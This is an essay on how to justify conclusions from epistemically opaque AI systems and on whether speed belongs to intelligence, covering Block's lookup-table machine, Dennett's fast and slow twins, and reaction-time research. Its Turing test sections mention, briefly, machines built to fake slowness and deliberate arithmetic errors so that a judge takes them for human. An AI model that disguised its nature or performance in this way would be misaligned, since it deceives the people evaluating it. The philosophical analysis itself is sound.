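# Justifying AI Conclusions When Their Internal Basis Is Hidden

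## What a hidden basis is and what it means to justify a conclusion

Many AI systems reach conclusions by steps that nobody can describe, not even the engineers who built them. A hospital's software marks a shadow on a scan as a likely tumour, or a bank's software turns down a loan. Anyone can read the output, and it is often correct, but nobody can readily say what it is based on. Philosophers of science call this *epistemic opacity*, or just opacity. A process is opaque to a person who does not or cannot know the steps that matter for judging its result. The term came out of a debate in the 2000s about computer simulations, and much of what philosophers now write about neural networks builds on that debate or disputes it.

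Opacity matters because it can affect *justification*, which is what makes a conclusion reasonable to believe. Few people who read a digital thermometer could say how it works, but it would be odd to call them unreasonable for believing they have a fever when it shows one. So opacity alone doesn't make a belief unjustified. It is harder to say what else a belief needs to be justified when its basis is hidden.

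### From input to output in a neural network

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. The input first becomes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a scan or a code for each piece of a word. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function (a common one replaces negative sums with zero). The results go into the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. For one layer:

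$$h_{k+1} = \sigma(W_k h_k + b_k)$$

Here $h_k$ is the list of numbers entering layer $k$, $W_k$ and $b_k$ are that layer's weights, and $\sigma$ is the non-linear function. A "deep" network has several such layers between input and output. The last layer outputs the answer, such as 0.93 for "tumour" or, in a language model, a probability for every word-piece that might come next. The software picks one word-piece, adds it to the text and runs the formula again. Language models also use some other operations, but those are plain arithmetic too.

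Nobody writes the weights by hand. They start out random, and a training program runs the network on a great many examples, computes a measure of error $L$, and shifts each weight $w$ slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

with $\eta$ setting the size of the shift. The feedback varies. As Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, explains, it may consist of the right answer to each example, or only of a broad target such as winning a game of Go, and some systems search for patterns with no feedback about which ones are useful. In none of these arrangements does a person decide what a given weight is for.

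The file of weights is a complete record of the formula, but it is nearly useless to a doctor who wants to know why this scan got 0.93. Each output depends on a vast number of weights together, and usually no single weight stands for "irregular edge" or "late payment". Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes such representations as implicit and distributed, meaning that we must transform the numbers or draw inferences from them before we can say what they refer to. In his example, a network might sort medical images into "cancer" and "non-cancer" using non-medical information that got into the images by mistake. Someone with every weight could reproduce the network's verdict exactly without noticing this mistake.

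### Humphreys on opacity and speed

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Two other philosophers, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, had claimed that computer simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, replied that they do, since they "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". He gave a weaker and a stronger definition:

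- A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person X at a time t if X, at t, does not know every one of its epistemically relevant elements.
- It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

Both definitions are relative to a person, so the same process can be opaque to a patient and clear to an engineer. The weaker one is also relative to a time, so study can remove that kind of opacity. The impossibility in the stronger one is practical. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that it depends on limits of time, money and computing power, and a being that could follow everything is logically possible.

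Humphreys had already proposed a cause of opacity in his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, in a passage that Durán reproduces in his lecture slides, *Hacia una epistemología de algoritmos*. If the computation were slowed down until a human could, in principle, examine each step, the process would become transparent. Humphreys concludes that opacity in computational science always has its "root cause" in practical constraints, chiefly the need for fast computation. People can't get around those constraints, so they have to stop insisting on transparency in this field.

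If a network uses each of its hundred billion weights once per word-piece, it does about a hundred billion multiplications to produce each one. A person doing one multiplication a second, without sleep, would need more than three thousand years to reproduce the first word-piece. "Speed" in this argument therefore concerns how many steps there are compared with how many a human can follow, and has little to do with how long a user waits. An answer that took the machine an hour may be far harder to follow than one that took it a second. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, includes this in his version of the definition, on which a process is opaque if the responsible person can't survey its steps in good time.

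The slow-motion argument is persuasive for simulations. A climate simulation computes approximate solutions to equations that scientists chose, so a reader who watched it in slow motion would mostly know what each step was for. Even so, the philosopher Eric Winsberg has argued that climate modellers don't always understand which features of a model account for its successes. The argument looks much weaker for a trained network. A reader who watched one in slow motion would see an extremely long list of correct multiplications. She could check every line and still have no idea why the scan counted as suspicious. The network's speed explains why nobody can check the computation by hand, but slowing it down would not help her understand why it leads to that conclusion. Humphreys seems to have later reached a similar view. According to Ratti, he described the opacity of deep networks as "representational"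 and attributed it to how their internal representations form and what they contain.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, try to repair the definition by reading the "epistemically relevant elements" as the steps of a justification. They say that a process is opaque to someone who can't access and survey all of these steps. Access fails when a machine generates and discards steps too fast for anyone to see them. A machine may also store every step, but the reader may still be unable to check them all in the time she has. Their example of a process that meets both requirements is a tiny program that prints a greeting, written in machine code by someone who already knows the processor's circuits.

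Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds a dilemma in the original wording. If we divide a simulation into large pieces, such as the state of the system at each moment, the pieces look relevant, but there are few enough of them that a scientist can know how each came out. If we divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it's doubtful that each addition is relevant to anything. He thinks the repair by Durán and Formanek avoids this dilemma, because nobody can check the whole computation by hand, however it is divided. He also thinks it is too narrow. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. This is vaguer than a test of checkability, but it suits neural networks better, since it covers the reader who has checked every multiplication and still doesn't understand why the network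 produced its output.

Julian Newman, a dissenter whom Durán and Formanek discuss, blames opacity on bad software engineering. He argues that well-designed software comes in modules that people can inspect and correct. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides detail on purpose. Even if Newman is right about simulations, his view hardly applies to a trained network, because no engineer laid out its inner workings.

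### Secrecy, lack of expertise and the rest

People who complain that an algorithm is a "black box" may be complaining about different things. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), which discusses systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or a state may keep the workings secret, which can be fixed by publishing them or letting an auditor in. The workings may be open to inspection but readable only by people with technical training, which can be fixed by hiring an expert. Or the opacity may come from the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they are useful, in which case neither disclosure nor training will remove it. This third kind is opacity "in principle", though "in principle" here refers to human limits, as Zednik's point about practical impossibility implies.

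A system's basis can be hidden by secrecy or by complexity, and confusing the two can lead to the wrong remedy. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) mentions COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Outsiders can't see inside it because it is proprietary. Its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand, so demanding new science would not address the problem.

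Müller classifies opacity by who doesn't know the reasons for a decision, rather than by the source of the opacity. He calls it "shallow" if only the people affected by the decision don't know. For example, a bank may tell an applicant only that the system has decided, even though the bank could find out why. Opacity is "standard" if the analysts don't know either, and "deep" if they could not possibly know. The excuse "no one can tell you" fits deep opacity but is an evasion if the opacity is shallow, and the applicant can't tell from the outside which kind she faces.

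The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes two kinds of opacity within the opacity that comes from machine learning itself. Doboszewski and Elder summarise the distinction as the difference between *how* a deep network learns and *what* it learns. How it learns is opaque because, although the update rule above is known, nobody can follow how billions of small shifts led to these weights and not to others. What it learns is opaque when we can't tell which features of a scan the network has come to respond to. At least in theory, we can know one without the other. For example, researchers might discover that a network responds to a stray mark in the corner of the image without being able to retrace how training produced that response. What the network learned usually matters more to someone deciding whether to believe an output, while how it learned bears more on whether the next network will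 have the same fault.

### Truth, justification, explanation and understanding

Suppose the software flags a scan and the patient does have a tumour. The conclusion is *true*, and it would be true even if the software had flagged scans at random. Whether the radiologist is *justified* in believing it is a separate question. A justified belief can also be false, since even an excellent test is sometimes wrong, and a doctor who relied on it in such a case was reasonable but unlucky.

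An *explanation* is an account of why the system gave this output. It can undermine the output rather than justify it. For example, "It flagged the scan because of a stray mark in the corner" explains the flag but is also a strong reason to disregard it. Müller draws a related distinction for decisions about people. Someone who asks why a bank refused her a credit card wants not only the causes of the refusal but also reasons that would show it was right. He adds that nobody expects full transparency from human decision-makers either, only a degree of justification that depends on the stakes.

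*Understanding* requires more than knowing a fact, since a person can learn from a trustworthy source that a result is correct without grasping why. A person may also understand either the system itself or the phenomenon it models. Beisbart's later paper *Digging deeper with deep learning?* discusses the philosopher Emily Sullivan's claim that scientists can understand a phenomenon using a model that is neither simple nor transparent. If Sullivan is right, a biologist could use a neural network to understand something about proteins without understanding the network.

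A notorious case shows that a classifier can score well without justifying its conclusions. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a network to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" using more than 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) reports that the network scored 0.954 on AUC, a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (Durán describes this as being right about 95% of the time, which is not quite what AUC measures.) When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy dropped to 48%, and they took this to show that the original result was not an artefact. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that anyone is a criminal on the basis of their face. He says a hopeless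 theory can still produce good scores on a chosen set of photographs, much as Ptolemy's astronomy predicted well while getting the motion of the planets wrong.

That verdict is plausible, but one can ask what exactly supports it. A defender of the network might say that if it got nearly all faces right, including new ones photographed under other conditions, it would be stubborn to deny that its outputs are evidence. One reply is that a score on 1,850 photographs doesn't establish that level of accuracy across conditions. Another is that no score could be enough without some reason to think that faces carry this information. Durán says that the point holds regardless of accuracy, which is closer to the second reply, and not everybody will agree with him.

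### Access to reasons, or a reliable process

Philosophers who study knowledge disagree about what justification requires. *Internalists* hold that the believer must have access to what justifies her belief, so that she could in principle give her reasons. *Externalists* deny this. The best-known form of externalism is *reliabilism*, which holds that a belief is justified if it came from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can describe that process.

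Durán applies the contrast to algorithms. He defends computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it. On this view, evidence of reliability can come from outside the algorithm. He opposes the view that she is justified if somebody has shown her the path through the algorithm that led to the output and she has reasons to think the algorithm actually took that path.

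"Internal" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. In epistemology it means internal to the believer, while in Durán's contrast it means internal to the algorithm. A radiologist who has read a careful trial of her software has reasons she can state, so she may satisfy an internalist even if she knows nothing about the software's weights. Opacity rules out only reasons based on the algorithm's inner workings, so internalists can still accept other reasons.

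The main objection to internalism is that its standard is too strict. Nobody can explain how their own visual system turns light into a recognised face, and scientists used microscopes well long before most of them could have defended every step between specimen and image. Doboszewski and Elder say it is a familiar point about instruments that people can establish trust in a process without understanding how it works. Humphreys is more cautious and says it has long been an open question how much a user must know about an instrument.

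Critics of externalism imagine someone whose hunches about a distant place are nearly always right, although she has never checked one and doesn't know where they come from. A simple reliabilist has to call her beliefs justified because the process is reliable, but to many people they look like lucky guesses from her point of view. A second difficulty is what philosophers call a *defeater*, information that takes away a justification someone had. If a technician tells the radiologist that the scanner is faulty, she should stop trusting it, even if the technician is mistaken. Reliability alone doesn't explain why, so reliabilists usually add a condition that does.

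For AI, the two views differ most over who needs to know the evidence for a result. If reliability is enough, a patient may be justified in believing a result that nobody at the hospital can defend. An internalist will want somebody, perhaps the patient herself, to have that evidence.

### A flagged scan, a machine-written proof and a refused loan

Suppose a network flags a chest scan as likely cancer, and a radiologist must decide what to do about the patient today. She needs to know how often such flags are right for similar scans and when the network tends to go wrong, especially when a stray mark misleads it. The patient needs a correct diagnosis above all, and enough information to agree to a biopsy or refuse one. It is far from clear that an account of the network's inner workings would help him with either. The hospital is responsible for thousands of scans, so it needs evidence from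 its own machines and patients, and a way to detect any decline in performance over time.

Suppose a language model writes a proof of a theorem. How the model found it may be entirely hidden, but the proof is itself an argument that a mathematician can check line by line. If each line follows, the proof's origin hardly matters. This works only if the proof is short enough. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to show that more than a thousand configurations each have a certain property. Beisbart recalls that Thomas Tymoczko called the proof unsurveyable because no human could check it by hand, and that Paul Teller objected that Appel and Haken *had* surveyed the configurations, with a computer's help. The user here, a mathematician who wants to build on the theorem, needs it to be correct. She may also want to understand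 why it holds, which a correct proof need not show. The people affected are those who later rely on the result, and they mostly need somebody competent to have checked it. A journal needs a checking procedure it can defend to its readers.

A bank's model scores a loan application as too risky, and the bank refuses it. The loan officer who uses the model needs to know when to override its score. The applicant needs more than high accuracy across all applicants. She wants to know what counted against her, whether it was true, whether it was fair to count it, and what she could change before applying again. In some places the law gives her a claim to reasons, though the extent of that claim is disputed. The bank needs good predictions of who will repay, and it must be able to show that the model does not discriminate against any group of applicants. Its evidence is weaker than the hospital's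 in one respect, because it does not find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, whereas a biopsy can show that a flagged scan was a false alarm.

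## Arguments over whether speed is part of intelligence

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the judge can't tell which is which. His paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, includes a sample conversation in which the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The respondent pauses for about 30 seconds and then answers 105,621, which is 100 too low.

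Turing doesn't say whether the respondent is the person or the machine, and the answer fits either. A person might well take half a minute over the sum and forget to carry a digit. A computer could get it right at once, but that would reveal that it was a machine, so one built to win would wait and then make a mistake. Conversely, in a passage that the philosopher Ned Block quotes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Turing remarks that a man pretending to be a machine would fail through "slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic".

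"Speed is part of intelligence" could mean that being intelligent is partly a matter of being fast, that a mind needs speed to get any use out of its intelligence, or that a quick answer is evidence about the process that produced it. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and the best-known arguments on the subject don't all address the same one.

### Block's lookup-table machine

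Block argues against the behaviourist view that being intelligent is just a matter of being able to behave in the right way, but he first improves that view. Turing's game depends on human judges, who may be too suspicious of an intelligent machine with an odd style, or too easily fooled by a stupid one. (Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.) Block therefore drops the judge's verdict and grants the behaviourist a definition of a "sensible" reply. He also speaks of a capacity to reply, so that someone who is paralysed or playing dumb still counts as intelligent. On the resulting view, conversational intelligence is the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. The definition does not specify how long the replies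 may take.

He then describes a machine that has this capacity. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. In his thought experiment, a huge team goes through them all and records every one in which at least one party's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies convincing, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue this way for the whole hour without saying anything silly, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

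From this he concludes that behaviour is intelligent only if the right sort of process produces it. He calls this view *psychologism*. More exactly, it is the view that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet one could be intelligent and the other not, because they process information differently. The view rules out only certain ways of producing the behaviour, so machines or Martians wouldn't have to think the way humans do to be intelligent.

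One objection is that the argument would rule out intelligence in any machine, since people design every machine and could claim credit for whatever it does. Block replies that if engineers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, the intelligence would be the machine's own, much as a child's is her own despite her parents' efforts. But if the lookup-table machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun for that conversation.

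Another objection is that Block has just given "intelligent" a new meaning. He answers with the example of Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is copying each one's moves against the other. People who learn this stop treating the games as evidence that Jones is a genius, without changing what they mean by "intelligent". This seems right about Jones, but it is less clear what the machine lacks. Block says in a footnote that a table that came into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers to echo, would be just as unintelligent because its processing is so elementary. He admits that he can't say much about the "richness" that intelligence requires.

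The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami has argued, against Block, that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, and that its internal processes are irrelevant. To defend this view, one must identify something in the behaviour that reveals the lack. Ignorance of recent news is not enough, because Block can have his team write the machine's replies as those of an intelligent castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years.

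### A small search through an enormous table

Block considers the complaint that his machine is impossibly large. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences. The number of strings is then

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

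which is far more than the number of particles in the universe.

He also describes a smaller version, arranged as a tree. The judge's possible opening remarks are the first branches. Under each, the programmers put a single reply, then a branch for everything the judge might say next, and so on. Only the judge's remarks now add branches, so Block's figures would give about $(10^{15})^{50} = 10^{750}$ complete conversations, which is a tiny fraction of the original number but still impractically large.

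Block doesn't discuss how long the tree takes to answer, but it follows from the design that it needs very little work. On each turn the machine goes down the one branch that matches what the judge has just typed. It can do so letter by letter, in which case a remark of a hundred letters takes a hundred steps, however many other branches there are. Even the original list needn't be slow if the strings are in alphabetical order. By checking the middle of the list and discarding half each time, the machine can find its place among $10^{1500}$ strings in about 5,000 comparisons. In general, if the judge has $b$ possible remarks on each of $n$ turns, then

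$$\text{conversations stored} \approx b^n, \qquad \text{comparisons needed} \approx n\log_2 b$$

So the storage explodes while the search stays short. A judge with a stopwatch would learn nothing from the machine's fast replies, whereas anybody who saw how big it was would know at once that something was odd. (In our universe a store that size would also be slow, because signals would take so long to cross it. Block gets round this by imagining a region where matter is infinitely divisible, so that the whole table fits into something the size of a head.)

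His main answer to the complaint about size is that size doesn't matter. Behaviourists were offering an account of what intelligence *is*, and one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute it.

### Replies from computer science and physics

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, held that the task of intelligence is to prevent an exponential explosion of search. This suggests amending the behaviourist definition so that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies *without* such an explosion. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pressed this objection on Block at a conference in 1978.

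Block's best answer is that the amendment concedes his point, because it places a condition on how the system works inside, and whoever adopts such a condition has accepted psychologism. He also poses a dilemma. If the system must only *postpone* the explosion for long enough, a variant of his machine might meet the condition. If it must avoid explosion altogether, humans may fail, since our own minds may use methods that would eventually explode. Finally, he thinks the condition is ad hoc and would admit other dubious cases, such as a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in her body. That computer solves the same equations over and over, so a longer conversation need not cause an explosion, yet Block doubts that it thinks.

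Another problem is that the condition, read literally, covers only search, and the tree's search is short. The condition must also cover storage to exclude the tree.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) provides terms for this from complexity theory, which studies how the resources a problem requires, such as time, memory or program length, grow with its size $n$. Complexity theorists generally call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial, such as $n^2$, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like $2^n$. By this standard, Block's machine is efficient in the number of steps it takes but not in the memory it needs, which grows exponentially.

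Aaronson allows, generously, that two people might exchange $10^{20}$ bits before one decides that the other is conscious. A table covering every such exchange would be finite, so in principle a computer could pass Turing's test. Someone who denies this must therefore claim that passing takes absurd amounts of time, memory or program text, and nobody has proved that. Aaronson also describes how many critics replied to John Searle, a philosopher who argued that running a program isn't enough for understanding. They granted that a giant table understands nothing, but said that a *compact and efficient* program that produced the same conversation would be different. It's hard to see how such a program could be so small unless it contained concepts and ways of learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds this reply "extremely interesting" but is reluctant to decide what has a mind based on the difference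 between polynomial and exponential growth.

According to his summary in the post *…“blockhead” argument…*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how much information space-time can hold and communicate in his paper *There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines*. He concluded that a machine relying on memorised answers could pass a Turing test lasting a few seconds at most.

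If the calculation is right, it helps those who read Turing more modestly. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, for example, hold that Turing never defined thinking and claimed only that a machine which does well in his game *in the actual world* thinks. No such tables exist in the actual world, so they can't be counterexamples to that claim. The calculation doesn't refute Block, though, because he needed only a logical possibility. He can also combine a smaller set of trees with tricks like Weizenbaum's. Shieber states his bound for memorising machines, and it isn't obvious that it covers such a hybrid. But the more the hybrid relies on the tricks, the less obvious it is that it has only a toaster's intelligence.

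### McDermott's reply that the table might think

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, has no patience with the bag of tricks. If somebody can shrink the table to a practical size and still pass the test, he says, they have done serious AI research and the result is no longer trivial. His own estimates show how much shrinking they would have to do. With 95 typable characters and a limit of 500 per remark, the judge has about $7.3 \times 10^{988}$ possible remarks on each turn. Restricting the judge mostly to 10,000 common words cuts this to about $3.3 \times 10^{367}$. For 50 exchanges he puts the whole tree at roughly $10^{17,500}$ nodes. (Multiplying out his figures gives about $10^{18,350}$, but it hardly matters.)

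His main argument is that the table could be a mind that somebody has optimised. Suppose an ordinary program models Aunt Bertha's psychology, and has beliefs and intentions if any program does. It runs in a loop, reading each remark, working out a reply from its stored knowledge and then updating that knowledge. Since the judge's possible remarks are finite in number, a compiler (software that rewrites programs into a form that runs better) could replace the step of reading a remark with a separate branch for each one. The remark is fixed within a branch, so the compiler can work out the reply beforehand and store only the result. It repeats this for every later turn until the hour is used up. This leaves an immense list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this and this, print that", which is Block's table.

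Each step leaves the behaviour unchanged, and real compilers routinely make smaller changes of this kind to speed programs up. McDermott finds no plausible point at which the program stopped being intelligent, and concludes that nobody can dismiss out of hand the idea that the table is intelligent.

This is ingenious, but a series of small changes can add up to a large one even if nobody can say where the line falls. It is also in tension with another part of his paper. McDermott disqualifies any table that a team of actors fills by acting out all the conversations, because the machine would then be passing on the actors' thoughts after a delay. But to work out a reply to a remark in advance, the compiler has to run the model's own reasoning on it. If the actors' table is only a recording of the actors, then the compiler's table seems to be only a recording of the model. McDermott would presumably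 answer that the compiler's transformations are mindless, as he says they are. That doesn't seem to help, because the model they run is not supposed to be mindless.

### Dennett's fast and slow twins

Block and his critics mostly leave time out of their arguments. Block at one point allows twelve hours between question and answer, so that people can eat and sleep. Dennett (1987) argues in *Fast Thinking* that time matters a great deal. He is replying to Searle, who held that the brain has special causal powers that no program could provide. Dennett agrees that the brain's causal powers matter, but thinks the important ones are the powers to control a body in real time.

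Dennett begins with *Flatland*, a nineteenth-century story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A sceptic once objected that such beings couldn't exist, because in two dimensions you can't wire each of five things to all the others without some of the wires crossing. Dennett answers that the signals could take turns at the crossings, like cars at traffic lights. A flat brain could therefore be as richly connected as you like, but it would be slower. He says speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to fend for itself is not practically intelligent, however complex it is.

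Dennett then imagines two machines running the same program, one of them about a million times slower than the other, perhaps because it is made of beer cans and string. A reply that takes the fast machine one second takes the slow one more than eleven days. In one sense they can do exactly the same things, because they compute the same function, but only the fast one can steer a body through the world. Dennett says that for this reason we may call the fast one "literally a mind" while withholding "that honorific" from the slow one.

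He concedes, however, that only *relative* speed counts. If everything that mattered in the environment happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligence could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. He explicitly denies that some mysterious new effect appears once a machine gets fast enough.

Dennett infers from this, with a good deal of hedging, that perhaps no electronic computer could run the right program fast enough, in which case only organic brains would have real-time intelligence. He cites Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, about 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the time. Supercomputers passed Sejnowski's figure long ago, though Dennett had warned that it might be far too low.

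### Does speed constitute intelligence?

Block's tree is a problem for anyone who thinks that fast, sensible answers are enough for intelligence. It produces such answers with very little work per turn, yet most people who hear about it agree that it isn't intelligent. Behaviourists and McDermott may reject that verdict, but not because the tree is fast. A behaviourist would judge the tree by its replies, and McDermott would attribute any intelligence in it to the model it came from.

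A system does not seem to need any particular speed to be intelligent. In a world that ran a million times slower, Dennett's slow twin would do everything its fast counterpart does here, with nothing inside it changed. If it would be intelligent there, then either it was intelligent all along or intelligence is partly a relation between a system and its surroundings, as being on time is. The word can be used in that relational way, but then a person would cease to be intelligent if the world around her sped up enough. Dennett mentions a suggestion that some patients with Parkinson's disease have brains that are terribly slowed down but otherwise normal, and he says the condition would be no less crippling for that. He is surely right, but it is natural to describe such a patient as an intelligent person whom the illness has slowed down, and the relational use makes that hard to say.

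The complexity replies don't really bring speed back into the definition. A method that takes $n^2$ steps does so whether each step lasts a microsecond or a second, so the fast and slow twins are equally efficient in the complexity theorist's sense. If some kind of efficiency is part of intelligence, as Newell and Simon thought, it is efficiency in how steps and storage grow with the task, not in how long each step takes.

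### Does intelligence need speed to be of use?

Dennett is right that speed matters for any task with a deadline. He compares the slow twin to missile-defence software that makes all the right decisions but runs a thousand times too slowly to intercept a missile. A correct weather forecast is also useless if it arrives after the weather.

How much speed a mind needs therefore depends on what it is for. An eleven-day wait for the slow twin to read a chest scan might be tolerable for a routine check but fatal in an emergency. If the twin were looking for a proof, the theorem would still be true when it finished. Dennett's examples mostly involve bodies moving through a changing world, so they make speed look more generally necessary than it is.

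Even knowledge seems to involve a time limit. Aaronson suggests that knowing Spanish, or the rules of bridge, is partly having a method for answering a range of questions in a reasonable time. A tourist who can translate any Spanish sentence, given a dictionary and a week, doesn't know Spanish in the ordinary sense. How much time is reasonable presumably depends on what people want the knowledge for, so the speed required is again relative.

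### Is speed evidence of the process behind an answer?

One difficulty, shown in Turing's specimen dialogue, is that a machine can always delay its reply. McDermott points out that Block's table would need to do this, since a judge who asked "Aunt Bertha" to add 347 and 702 and then to divide 40,803 by 203 would expect the division to take her longer. If every reply came at the same rate, the judge would soon unmask the program. His solution is to store with each reply a list of times, in milliseconds, for printing each character. The program can then take longer to answer a harder problem without doing any arithmetic.

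A fast answer carries some information because a device can fake slowness but not speed. If it can perform only so many steps per second, an answer given after one second can't depend on more than that many steps taken since the question arrived. This rules out a long calculation in that second, but not any amount of work done earlier. Block's programmers did all of their work before the judge sat down, and a trained neural network likewise answers with weights that took a long time to produce. A single quick reply could come from retrieval, from a short and clever inference, or from a crude shortcut that happens to work. We may learn more from patterns in response times over many problems, which is why psychologists record them.

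Dennett thought speed could be evidence of the process that produced it. He would have bet a considerable sum that an organic brain was controlling anything with the real-time cleverness of C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*. This inference was only as reliable as his beliefs about what other hardware could do, and today nobody would infer an organic brain from a quick, fluent reply on a screen.

Size is better evidence, at least against a lookup table. A language model with a hundred billion weights can't store a reply for each of $10^{750}$ conversations, so if it talks sensibly for an hour on whatever topic the judge chooses, it must be using a more compact method. Its size doesn't show what that method is, or rule out that the model retrieved a particular answer more or less whole from its training data.

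Whether a machine is intelligent may not matter much to someone deciding whether to believe its answer. Suppose excellent doctors had filled in Block's table. A patient who typed in her symptoms would get excellent advice from an unintelligent machine, and if she knew who had written the entries, she would have a good reason to take it. The speed of the answer would not help her judge it, because advice from a table filled in by careless people would arrive just as quickly.

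## What measured speed shows about people and machines

Psychologists have measured reaction times for well over a century, and many hoped that a simple measure of speed would reveal something about intelligence. In this research, "intelligence" means a test score, or a general factor that researchers calculate from several tests because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Block and Dennett meant something broader, but researchers can compare test scores with reaction times.

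### Reaction times and intelligence scores

Deary, Der and Ford (2001), in *Reaction times and intelligence differences*, tested 900 people aged 56 on a small device with a display and a row of buttons. In the simple test, participants rested a finger on one button and pressed it as soon as a zero appeared. In the four-choice test, one of four digits appeared and they pressed the matching button. They also took part of the Alice Heim 4, a general intelligence test. People with shorter average reaction times tended to score higher on the intelligence test, with a correlation between time and score of −0.31 for the simple test and −0.49 for the four-choice test. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, about 10% for the simple test and 24% for the four-choice test.

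Later results agree fairly well. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, analysed 2,196 people from the Glasgow area in three groups, aged 30, 50 and 69. Intelligence correlated with four-choice reaction time at −0.44, −0.47 and −0.53, strengthening with age, and with simple reaction time at about −0.3 in every group. Pooling the groups strengthened the four-choice correlation to −0.58, but this figure is misleading because older people are slower and also score lower, so age alone produces some of the correlation. They also found that simple reaction time is more closely related to intelligence among low scorers than among high scorers, which makes it a poor way to tell a clever person from a very clever one.

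*Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. According to Der and Deary, the review's correlations between intelligence and reaction time ranged from −0.22 for simple tests to −0.40 for tests with eight choices. These are weaker than the Scottish figures. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, attributes low averages in such reviews to samples with too little variation in ability. If everyone in a study is a university student, for example, their intelligence doesn't vary much, so its correlation with reaction time tends to be weaker.

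The correlation is real and moderate, but part of it may come from the intelligence test itself. The part of the Alice Heim 4 that these studies used has 65 questions and a ten-minute limit, or about nine seconds per question, so someone who reads and writes faster will answer more of them. A test without a time limit would be a better check. One of the studies below used such a test, and its scores had correlations of only 0.23 and 0.16 with two measures of processing speed (positive because a high score on those measures means fast). The comparison is rough because the participants and speed tests were different. Training people to process information faster also doesn't seem to improve their performance on tasks they haven't practised, which is a reason to doubt that speed makes people intelligent.

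### Longer times on harder problems

Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, used data from 1,176 people who had taken a matrix reasoning test, a series of 24 increasingly difficult visual puzzles that require finding the rule behind a pattern. People who solved more puzzles were faster on simple speed tests, as expected from the older research. But they took longer to reach correct answers on the puzzles than people who solved fewer. The correlation between the number of correct answers and the median time for a correct answer was 0.72.

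This could be a result of how the test works. It stops after five wrong answers in a row, so good solvers reach harder puzzles, which take longer. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared people on each puzzle separately. Higher scorers gave correct answers faster on the first eight puzzles but were slower on the other sixteen.

Guessing may still explain some of the difference. The comparison covers only correct answers, and a weak solver who gets a hard puzzle right may have picked the right option by luck, which doesn't take long. Able solvers would then look slow mainly because the others had barely tried. Schirner and colleagues prefer a brain-based explanation. They built computer models of the brains of 650 participants, and in their simulations less synchronised activity made decision circuits decide too early, while more synchrony gave them time to combine evidence. In the actual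 participants, however, the link was weak, with a correlation of only 0.13 between average connectivity across brain regions and the time people took over correct answers.

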